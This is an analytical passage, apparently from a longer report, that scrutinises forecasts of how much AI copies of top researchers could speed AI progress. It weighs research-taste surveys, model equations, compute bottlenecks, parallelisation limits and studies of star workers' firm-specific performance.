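The other estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted starts from interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 digital copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The copies had the same skills as the originals, so the question was only about the effect of having more and faster workers.

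Over the shortest period each person considered, the speed-ups are 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20 times. Their geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, is 5. Some estimates also varied with the length of the period. One researcher expected three years of progress to take less than four months, a tenfold speed-up, but ten years of progress to take three or four years. Another expected the speed-up to grow over time.

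Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5 because the question was about AI progress as a whole. They attribute about half of that progress to larger training runs, which more researchers would not speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 to raise every copy to the level of the best. The result is about 25, or 24 in their simulation, and they were surprised by how close this was to the 26 from their own calculation.

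The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same 2.5 from the same survey. The estimate based on the interviews also has no penalty for lack of diversity, although making everyone a copy of the best would remove the variety that Forethought's scenario preserved. With the same penalty as before, it would fall to about 12. One interviewee's answer of 20 raises the mean from 3.5 to 5. Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

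The interviewees also disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One argued that many people already excel at this and that noisy data limit how good anyone can be. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that AI workers might pick more of those. Numerical estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments ran from 10% to a factor of five. The interviewees were asked about spending more time on design, so their answers don't measure differences between researchers. But if near-perfect design would save only 10 or 15%, a top researcher can't be three times as good at it as an average one.

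Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried listing every way in which superhuman researchers might save time, estimating each one and multiplying. This gave a speed-up of 417 times, which they rejected as too high. Multiplying the interviewees' estimates for the separate factors also gave a higher figure, an average of 14, which was nearly three times what the same people had said when asked about the total. The factors may overlap, so that the same saved hour is counted more than once. The calculation that gives 26 also multiplies separate guesses, though fewer of them.

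### Eight opinions about the best researchers

The factor of 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, the median answer in the survey of eight friends described in the opening section. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the survey between November 2024 and March 2025, and their own guess before seeing the answers was 4. The median answer for the part due to choosing experiments and interpreting results was 3.25. If the parts multiply, engineering and everything else account for the remaining factor of 1.9.

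Taking the square root shrinks the gap much more than using a simple average would. If productivity within the company is lognormal and "the best" means the 99.9th percentile, the mean is only 1.19 times the median, and raising everyone to the top would multiply output by 5.2 rather than 2.5. The smaller figure makes sense if the best researchers already influence a far larger share of the work than their share of the staff, for example by deciding which projects get computing power. That may well be true of a real AI company, but the survey had no question about it.

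A survey of eight people is weak evidence of the typical opinion. Even if they had been a random sample, the range with a 93% chance of containing the true median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. They were also friends of two forecasters who expect very rapid progress, and may share some of the forecasters' views.

Nobody has worked at a company where everyone equals the best, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. The respondents had to judge their colleagues by their achievements. A researcher known for one celebrated result may have been lucky or had more computing power than others, and a colleague could easily credit all of it to skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for some of this uncertainty with a 90% range of 1.25 to 5 around the 2.5. At the lower end, the penalty for copying would more than cancel the gain.

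### Beyond the best human

The survey has a larger effect on the next stage of the forecast. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two median-to-best gaps above the best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland use only the taste part of the gap, because engineering should no longer slow research. They multiply the earlier factor of 25 by 3.25 squared and round the result to 250.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the survey. If the true gap in taste were 2, the multiplier would be 100, and if it were 5, the multiplier would be 625.

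The forecast also assumes that skill can keep rising far above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of sharply diminishing returns among the best people. They speculate that a population the size of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the research taste of today's best. But this doesn't follow from their survey if taste is lognormal. Taking the 3.25 as the 99.9th percentile, the best of a million researchers would have slightly less than twice the taste of the best of a thousand, and the best of a billion would have about three times as much. A tenfold lead would need a distribution with a much heavier tail, or a mind unlike any human's, which they consider next.

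### The successor model puts research taste at the centre

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast with the one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new forecast treats coding and research taste separately and multiplies taste by the amount of experimental work a company does, so doubling everyone's taste has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments.

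Kokotajlo and Lifland had already explained why they think taste is different from other skills. Suppose implementing experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If AI only saved time on the other half, research could never go more than twice as fast. But if AI chose experiments worth five times as much, progress could be much more than twice as fast. Extra coding labour helps only up to a point, after which the company is waiting for computers to finish its experiments. Lifland told Filan that, as he recalled, unlimited coding labour alone would speed up research by a factor of about 15 in the new model.

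The definition of a superhuman AI researcher also changed. Such a system now needs taste as good as that of a company whose human researchers are all as skilled as its best one, but it no longer has to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous. The definition therefore assumes what the copying argument tries to show, leaving open when such a system will arrive and how much it will help.

In the original parameter settings, research taste is lognormal and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The lognormal formula from the opening section gives the rest:

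1. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the middle, so σ = ln(3.7) ÷ 3.09 ≈ 0.42.
2. The mean is exp(0.42² ÷ 2) ≈ 1.09 times the median.
3. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile therefore multiplies average taste by 3.7 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 3.4.

The new model produces a larger gain than 2.5 from a smaller gap than the survey's 6.25. The main reason is that it measures a company's taste by the simple mean of its researchers' taste and drops the assumption that current staff are already halfway to the top. Under the old rule, a gap of 3.7 would give a gain of only 1.9.

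A simple mean probably understates the influence of the best people, who often set the direction for everyone else. The modellers planned to replace the mean but ran out of time. If each researcher's influence were proportional to their taste, the company's effective taste would be 1.31 times the median, and the gain would fall from 3.4 to 2.8.

Some independent evidence supports a spread of this size. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a personal factor Q for physicists with a σ of about 0.46, which would put the 99.9th percentile at about 4.1 times the median. But Q describes physicists' citations, so the match with the taste of AI company staff could be a coincidence.

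### Fifty times the median

The new model still defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that exceeds the top human by twice the gap between the top human and the median. The top human is about three standard deviations above the median, so the AI researcher is about nine above the median. Each gap multiplies taste by 3.7, so three gaps give 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median.

On a bell curve, about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the middle. No survey of human researchers can show whether such a person would have ideas 50 times as good, or whether the question makes sense.

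The modellers reply that they also set an upper limit on taste. As AI systems approach that limit, each further standard deviation adds less, so taste grows more slowly than the simple formula implies. They consider the formula a good approximation near the human range, and a survey of 12 people gives it slight support. According to the answers, each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same amount between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, but the survey doesn't show whether this holds for the next six standard deviations.

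### Would better taste feed on itself?

The size of the human gap also affects whether AI progress would speed up or slow down once AI does all the research. Better software gives AI better taste, which helps it find further improvements, but those improvements get harder to find. AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" when better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

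Two numbers decide this. One, β, is how many doublings of accumulated research it takes to double the efficiency of AI software. The other, m, is how many doublings of taste result from that improvement. If m is larger than β, progress accelerates. The exact relationship is

length of each doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(β ÷ m − 1)

In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity, though one occurs in 38% of the simulations.

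Lifland told Filan that the modellers estimate m by combining the gap between median and top researchers, taken mostly from surveys, with an estimate of how fast AI will move through that range. They based the speed estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other tasks. If AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations from each improvement, m grows in proportion to the logarithm of the gap. With everything else unchanged, a gap of 5.3 instead of 3.7 would make m equal to β, and a larger gap would make progress accelerate. A handful of opinions is too few to distinguish reliably between 3.7 and 5.3.

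Lifland has since raised his estimate of the gap, while Kokotajlo has kept his. In its update of August 2026, AI Futures Project gives these values for the median-to-top gap, from which the other columns follow:

| Forecaster | Top ÷ median taste | σ | Mean ÷ median | Gain from raising everyone to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 3.7 | 0.42 | 1.09 | 3.4 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | 4 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 3.6 |
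| Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update | 4.35 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 3.9 |

Lifland also raised his figure for how fast AI moves through the human range, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Halstead uses 2.69 and Kokotajlo uses 3. If nothing else had changed since December, Lifland's two revisions would have reduced the 20% slowdown to about 7%. But the same update also added the time it takes to train a new model to the calculation, which makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

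An earlier revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An earlier date doesn't by itself make the best researcher more valuable.

Lifland raised the taste figures because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, its preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on research-taste tasks whose answers can be checked. A different test was less favourable. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety proposals, and kept the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt most confident. They estimate that human researchers agree with these judgements 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

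One of the two tests relies on the results of experiments, and the other relies on preferences between proposals, which may reflect fashion. Both compare AI with human researchers, but the forecast also depends on how much more progress the best researcher makes than the median one, which neither test measures.

Opinion surveys are a poor substitute, because people misjudge even their own productivity. AI Futures Project itself cites a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that people consistently overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Respondents to the taste surveys had a harder task, because they had to judge other people in a hypothetical company.

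METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts AI research without separating taste from engineering, so it needs no estimate of the gap. As a result, its model can predict when AI will take over research but not how fast progress will be afterwards. METR notes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made research many times more efficient.

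### What other forecasters expect

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a related question more directly: if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, would AI progress become more than three times as fast? The respondents were 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines larger training runs and better algorithms into one figure. Progress counted as a threefold acceleration if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018.

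This threshold is much lower than a progress multiplier of 25. If software accounts for half of normal progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, and training runs keep growing at their usual rate, then software has to improve 5 times as fast to make overall progress 3 times as fast. A multiplier of 25 would make overall progress 13 times as fast.

| Condition | Experts, median probability | Superforecasters, median probability |
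|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts'. Even under this condition, the median forecaster in each group did not expect a threefold acceleration. A stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, made more difference. Under that condition, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

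The deadline may explain some of the low figures. If AI reached the required level during 2027, little time would be left for a two-year period of rapid growth before 2029. Someone who expected the acceleration to start a year later would have to give a low probability, even if they agreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland about its size.

The survey is also too small to settle the matter. With eight experts, the median can stay at 20% while individual estimates move far in opposite directions, and participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR describes the results as only suggestive and says the group does not represent AI experts in general. Five of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, a master's degree in a field relevant to AI or research experience in machine learning.

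## Why might a workforce of top researchers fail to multiply research?

Researchers share computers, laboratories and trial patients, and making everyone as good as the best does not create more of these. In AI research, the gain depends mainly on what the best researchers do better. A company with the same computers gains little if they code faster, but it may gain almost as much as the gap between individuals suggests if they choose better experiments. Copies of an AI system may also repeat one another's work, and every advance leaves fewer easy ideas to find.

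### Faster coding or better choices?

The AI Futures Model, described in the previous section, has an equation for experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work a company completes in a given time:

throughput = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is coding labour. Both start at 1, and w is the weight on computing, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ (rho) controls how well labour and computing can replace each other. If ρ were 1, the company could make up for any shortage of computing by adding coders. If ρ is negative, adding coders can raise output only up to a ceiling. The modellers' median estimate is −0.155, so labour can replace computing only to a limited extent.

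Before labour enters the equation, the model raises it to the power 0.5, because each extra person working in parallel adds less than the last. Four times as many coders therefore count as only twice as much labour. (Computing gets a milder discount, with a power of 0.65.)

As an illustration, give labour and computing equal weight and make every coder 3.7 times as productive, which is the gap the model originally used for research taste:

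1. The discount for parallel work turns 3.7 into 3.7^0.5, or 1.92.
2. Raising 1.92 to the power −0.155 gives 0.904.
3. Computing has not changed, so its term is still 1, and the average of the two is 0.952.
4. Raising 0.952 to the power 1/(−0.155) gives a throughput of about 1.4.

The model multiplies throughput directly by research taste, with no such discount, so if taste improves by a factor of 3.7 and nothing else changes, research effort rises by the same factor. If the best researchers' advantage came equally from coding productivity and taste, a factor of 1.92 in each, research effort would rise by a factor of about 2.3.

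Equal weights for coding labour and computing give a high estimate of what better coders add. The weight on computing has to be about 0.66 to reproduce the limit that Lifland recalled, a 15-fold speed-up from unlimited coding labour. With that weight, the better coders raise throughput only 1.24-fold, and even a thousand times as much coding labour would raise it only 2.7-fold.

The equation may, however, underestimate the gain from good coders. It treats one person who works 3.7 times as fast like 3.7 people, although a faster worker doesn't have to coordinate with anyone extra. Without the discount for parallel work, the gain with equal weights would be 1.9, still only about half of the individual gap.

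A forecaster therefore needs to know which skill accounts for the gap between average and top researchers, but most measurements can't distinguish one skill from another. A scientist with four times as many papers may choose better problems or write faster. The forecasters did ask about research taste separately in their two surveys, but only eight people answered the survey behind the original forecast and only 12 answered the one behind the AI Futures Model.

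The direct multiplication is also an assumption. Sholto Douglas, a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, has explained that a change can help a small model but hurt a large one, so researchers have to guess which ideas to test on larger models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes him and suggests that the people who make these guesses may already be close to the limit of what is possible. If so, a system that guesses much better than the average researcher might guess only slightly better than the people who now make the biggest decisions.

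Some good ideas also need more computing power before they are useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for the main phase of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. A company that could not build larger models might find such ideas sooner but still have to wait to benefit from them. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their companies kept building larger ones. They might have looked for different methods if their supply of computing had been fixed.

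### Can researchers replace computers?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to use company data to estimate how well labour and computing can substitute for each other in AI research. They had 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, and the amount and price of computing.

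Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. A company that can easily use computing in place of researchers should have started using far more computing per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have kept the ratio about the same.

Economists measure this response by the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads a company to use 2% more computing per employee. When computing stays fixed, extra labour can keep raising research output if the elasticity is above 1, but output eventually reaches a ceiling if it is below 1. The AI Futures Model's value of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, measured after the discounts.

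Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. One uses the raw amount of computing, and the other uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, on the theory that researchers need to test ideas at that size.

| What counts as the research input | Main estimate | DeepMind only | 2020 onwards | Computing prices calculated differently |
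|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing | 2.58 | 2.30 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.77 | −0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. The versions of the estimate differ because computing became cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages.

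A forecast depends heavily on which elasticity of substitution between labour and computing it uses. If the two are weighted equally and labour increases a hundredfold while computing stays fixed, research effort would increase about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 in the last column is below 1, which would change the first version's answer from substitutes to weak complements. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

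The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing for research and development and final training runs took 10%. The two estimates may define research differently. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting its value wrong would not matter, because it would cancel out of the comparison. If it changed over time, the assumption could distort both results, especially that of the second version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments a company could run never varied.

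There is no better estimate yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive and listed no newer ones. They suggest that an AI company could randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets and see how much each achieves. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

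People can be the bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out what happens if AI can do some research tasks but not others, and the tasks depend on one another. Even with unlimited computing to run AI researchers, there is an upper limit:

maximum research ÷ research by people alone = 1 ÷ (1 − s)^(1/(1 − k))

Here s is the share of tasks that AI can do, and k is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below 1. If AI can do 90% of tasks and k is 0.5, research can reach at most 100 times its original level. If k is close to zero, so that every task is indispensable, the limit is 10 times. If AI can do only half the tasks, the limits for those two values of k are 4 times and 2 times. None of these limits depends on how good the copies are at the tasks they can do.

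### Is a copy worth the computing it uses?

An AI researcher runs on chips that could be running experiments. Inference Magazine argues that if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, "it makes sense to run zero copies", because the company would gain more by using the chips for that person's next experiment. An additional ordinary human researcher also takes up computing that the best people could have used.

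We can estimate this loss from a remark by Douglas, who thought the Gemini programme might be five times as fast with ten times the computing. If the same relationship holds for small changes, diverting 10% of the experiments' computing to AI researchers would slow progress by about 7%. The AI researchers would then have to make the remaining experiments about 8% more valuable to make up for this. If they used half the computing, they would have to make the remaining experiments 62% more valuable.

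AI copies of a top researcher use computing that could otherwise run experiments, so they help only if their ideas are sufficiently better than the ones they replace. If the best human already chooses every experiment, copies that merely match that person add nothing, and the argument for running zero copies is correct. But if many researchers of varying ability share the computing, the copies could replace their ideas with better ones. In the AI Futures Model's original settings, raising everyone to the top level multiplies average research taste (skill at choosing experiments) by 3.4. On Douglas's figures, that gain would be worth having even if the copies used up to about 83% of the computing for experiments.

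Inference Magazine also expects a company to ignore an AI system whose ideas are only 90% as good as the best human's. This follows only if nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one before running the experiment. Suppose the value of ideas is lognormally distributed with a σ of 1, and the AI's ideas are worth 90% as much on average. A random AI idea would be better than a random human one 47% of the time, so a company that could rank ideas even roughly would want to use some from each.

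Besides choosing experiments, AI workers can save computing power by finding bugs before a long run starts or making the code more efficient. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working without human help, achieved several recent savings in the cost of running the company's models. Inference Magazine itself acknowledges that progress could be much faster if AI researchers are cheap to run or can predict the results of experiments much better than people can.

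Companies already run many copies of AI systems that are not as good as their best researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence against a literal reading of "zero copies". But it doesn't show how much computing OpenAI would give to AI systems that propose experiments, and the announcement didn't include the share itself, so a 100-fold rise could mean going from 0.01% to 1%.

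### A hundred Einsteins

Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two research teams that discover the same thing have made only one discovery. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses this difference to argue that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

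Multiplying research is harder if the researchers think alike. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, writes that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases. He suggests this could matter even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

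Repeated work and shared blind spots are different problems. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising directions and 100 researchers. If each picks one at random, they will explore about 63 directions. If the researchers are copies that all prefer the same ten, they will explore ten at most. A coordinator could prevent the repeated work by giving each copy a different direction, and copies would probably accept their assignments more readily than people do. But if no copy would think of a promising direction, the coordinator won't assign it.

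Shared errors also make copies less useful for checking one another. If ten researchers estimate how well an experiment will turn out, and their errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates removes most of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of even a million estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, it is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones.

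Nobody knows how large the correlation would be among AI systems good enough to replace top researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's penalty for it, which halves their predicted speed-up, is a guess. Developers could reduce the correlation by giving the copies different instructions, papers and experimental records, or by training them further in different specialities. Trammell expects such training eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains. However, copies pushed away from the best researcher's way of thinking may become worse researchers on average.

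Even a varied workforce has to do some steps in sequence. Trammell imagines a robot factory that keeps adding engineers to raise its productivity. However many it adds, productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because the engineers have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and use the results to plan the next round. Better tools can raise the limit on how fast productivity grows. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let the engineers run many tests at once.

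Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can read one another's code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. After that, coordination problems won't slow progress if coordination tools improve fast enough to keep up with the growing number of AI researchers. If the tools fall behind, progress may accelerate more slowly or settle at a faster but steady rate. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

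### Each improvement makes the next one harder

Progress also becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors required ever more research effort. A workforce of top researchers would reach the harder ideas sooner.

For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. On that estimate, doubling research effort eventually doubles the software's efficiency, but it does not permanently double the speed of progress.

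Suppose raising all researchers to the top level produces a one-time 3.4-fold increase in research effort, and all other inputs keep growing as before. Progress speeds up at first, then returns to its usual rate as ideas get harder to find. Software eventually becomes 3.4 times as efficient as it would have been, a gain that ordinary progress would have achieved in about 13 months.

The AI Futures Model implies a larger gain because it applies diminishing returns to labour and computing but not to taste. Under its median estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, the same 3.4-fold gain in taste would eventually make software about 49 times as efficient. That equals about three and a half years of progress if efficiency normally triples each year. It is still a one-time gain and does not by itself make progress permanently faster.

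Research will keep accelerating only if each generation of AI improves research productivity enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to sustain acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

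### Trials, instruments and waiting

Some research includes steps that more computing cannot speed up. Even in AI, each new generation of models takes time to train. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time as one of two major obstacles to runaway software progress, along with the fixed amount of computing for experiments.

In medicine, the wait can be much longer. Inference Magazine reports that the malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials. It also estimates that the United States, which has about 146,000 medical scientists, would need about 1.4 million people to run ten times as many experiments with ideas of the same quality. The country would also need new laboratories, which typically take a year or two to build.

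Suppose a new drug needs two years of laboratory research and eight years of trials. Researchers who did the laboratory work 3.7 times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to about 8.5, making the whole process only 1.17 times as fast.

Better choices could help much more. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and better researchers raised this to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many useful drugs, although each would still take eight years to test. Better drugs may also need smaller trials, because detecting an effect twice as large generally takes about a quarter as many patients. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay that Inference Magazine quotes that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and he notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. Inference Magazine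 is less hopeful. It points out that semaglutide, a very successful drug for diabetes and obesity, came into widespread use only in recent years, although its inventors filed the first patents in 2008.

The same reasoning applies to computing. AI Futures Project suggests that a company with an enormous supply of AI labour would move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Its model leaves out this shift, which is one of the two main reasons Lifland puts the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within three years at 60%, above the model's 43%.

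Researchers can sometimes avoid a slow experiment. Biologists used to work out the structure of a protein by purifying it, growing crystals and examining them with X-rays. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts many structures without these steps, and Inference Magazine admits that it would not have foreseen this in 2014. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that people had worked out by experiment, and many fields have no such collection. Biomedical laboratories, for example, rarely publish their failed experiments or record them in a form that an AI system could easily learn from.

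## How much of a top performer's output belongs to the job?

Top performers usually keep most of their output when they change jobs or lose a close collaborator. Star stock analysts who changed banks did about 20% worse on average, and inventors produced about 15% less after a co-inventor died, measured by patents weighted by citations. AI copies could lose less where a company's knowledge is in its records, and more where a job depends on trust, authority or physical presence.

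### Familiarity with the workplace

To separate a worker's contribution to performance from the workplace's, a researcher would ideally observe the same person in two workplaces at the same time. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) comes close to this with data on more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals, while the nurses and technicians typically worked at only one.

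Huckman and Pisano counted how many bypasses each surgeon had done in the previous quarter, at the same hospital and elsewhere, and compared this with the death rate among the surgeon's patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. About 18 extra operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall in the predicted death rate from 1.8% to about 1.5%. Extra operations elsewhere made almost no difference. The published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), reached the same conclusion.

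It is less clear how much practice carries over between hospitals. The estimated benefit of an operation elsewhere is so imprecise that it might be almost as large as the benefit of one at the same hospital. If the two were equally useful, a difference as large as the one in the data would arise by chance 3% of the time, or 13% once Huckman and Pisano allow for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypasses. They also describe a surgeon whose adjusted death rate was 0.7% at one hospital (one death in 143 operations) and 3.6% at another (five in 74), but the deaths were few and they chose the example for its contrast.

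Surgeons don't choose hospitals at random. If a surgeon and a hospital suit each other from the start, good results may attract more patients, and those results would then be wrongly attributed to practice. The effect is also modest. Huckman and Pisano calculate that if an average surgeon who split patients 60/40 between two hospitals moved them all to the main one, the death rate would fall from 3% to about 2.7%.

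Stock analysts seem to have less to lose from a move. In New York, where most of them work, they can change banks and still cover the same industry for the same clients. Of the people on Wall Street interviewed for *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), 85% said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm.

Groysberg and colleagues followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted analysts as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the top four in their industry, based on client scores. Stars who changed banks did about 20% worse on average and had not recovered five years later. Those who moved between similar banks recovered after two years, presumably because they had learned how the new firm worked. *Can They Take it With Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) argues that if even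 analysts have skills tied to one firm, people in many other professions probably do too.

If the scores measured output, a star analyst who produced twice the average before moving would still produce 1.6 times the average after a 20% fall.

### Resources that stay with the employer

Performance fell most among analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch told Groysberg and colleagues that he had spent three days trying to get information his old assistant could have obtained in under an hour. The performance of analysts who moved from a smaller bank to one of the six often did not fall, but it did not improve either.

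Groysberg and colleagues also cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. If the same split applied to the logarithm of a researcher's output, the researcher would account for a factor of only about 1.4 in a lasting threefold advantage. But fund returns are a poor model for research, and the split may be very different in other work.

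The analysts' scores also have problems. Clients rated service and responsiveness as well as stock picks, and a bank with more assistants and salespeople can provide better service whoever the analyst is. An analyst already ranked first could not rise further, so the rankings might hide a benefit from joining a bigger bank.

Part of the fall in analysts' performance after a move may be regression to the mean, because rivals are most likely to approach an analyst after an exceptional year. Comparing movers with stars who stayed corrects for this only if the movers had not been luckier than the stayers. Luck alone would not explain why the fall depended on which bank they joined, but the biggest banks may have picked analysts who were still improving.

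Some resources go to a star only because other people go without. A surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may be able to insist on its best anaesthetist and nurses, and Huckman and Pisano found weak evidence that this influence improves results. At the banks, research directors decided how much of the budget each analyst received. An employer could make a thousand copies of the favoured surgeon or analyst, but it could not give all of them the best nurses or the largest share of the budget. A forecaster who credits every copy with the star's full advantage therefore includes a gain that copying can't reproduce.

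### Partners who know each other's work

Analysts who took colleagues with them did better than those who moved alone. The later version of *Can They Take It With Them?* reports no significant decline in performance among analysts who moved with colleagues, either at first or in the long run. However, an analyst who can persuade a whole team to leave may be unusually good.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, avoided most of this selection by studying partnerships that ended because one of the inventors died. They used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

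The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths. Eight years afterwards, the bereaved inventors earned about 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have. This is a large effect for the loss of one partner, since the survivors had about eight patents each on average and had shared fewer than two of them with the person who died.

Surviving co-inventors did not replace the lost joint work with projects of their own. Their total patent output fell by about 9%, and even the number of patents they made without the dead partner fell by about 3%. Colleagues at the same firm who had never invented anything with the dead person produced slightly more patents, so the decline came from the loss of the partnership rather than from disruption at the firm.

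Part of the loss may be due to the absence of a very able person. The loss was larger when the dead inventor had been a high earner, and Jaravel and colleagues found no significant effect on survivors who had earned much more than the partner they lost. A copy of an able AI system could fill that gap immediately. But the loss also occurred when partners had similar earnings, and it was larger if they had worked together for longer. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners mostly learn to work well together over several projects, rather than being a good match from the start. If so, even an equally able new partner would need time to learn to work with the survivor.

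Company bankruptcies provide another test, because they break up some teams and leave others together. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that American inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. The most successful teams may have been the ones that chose to stay together, so the partnership may not explain all of this improvement.

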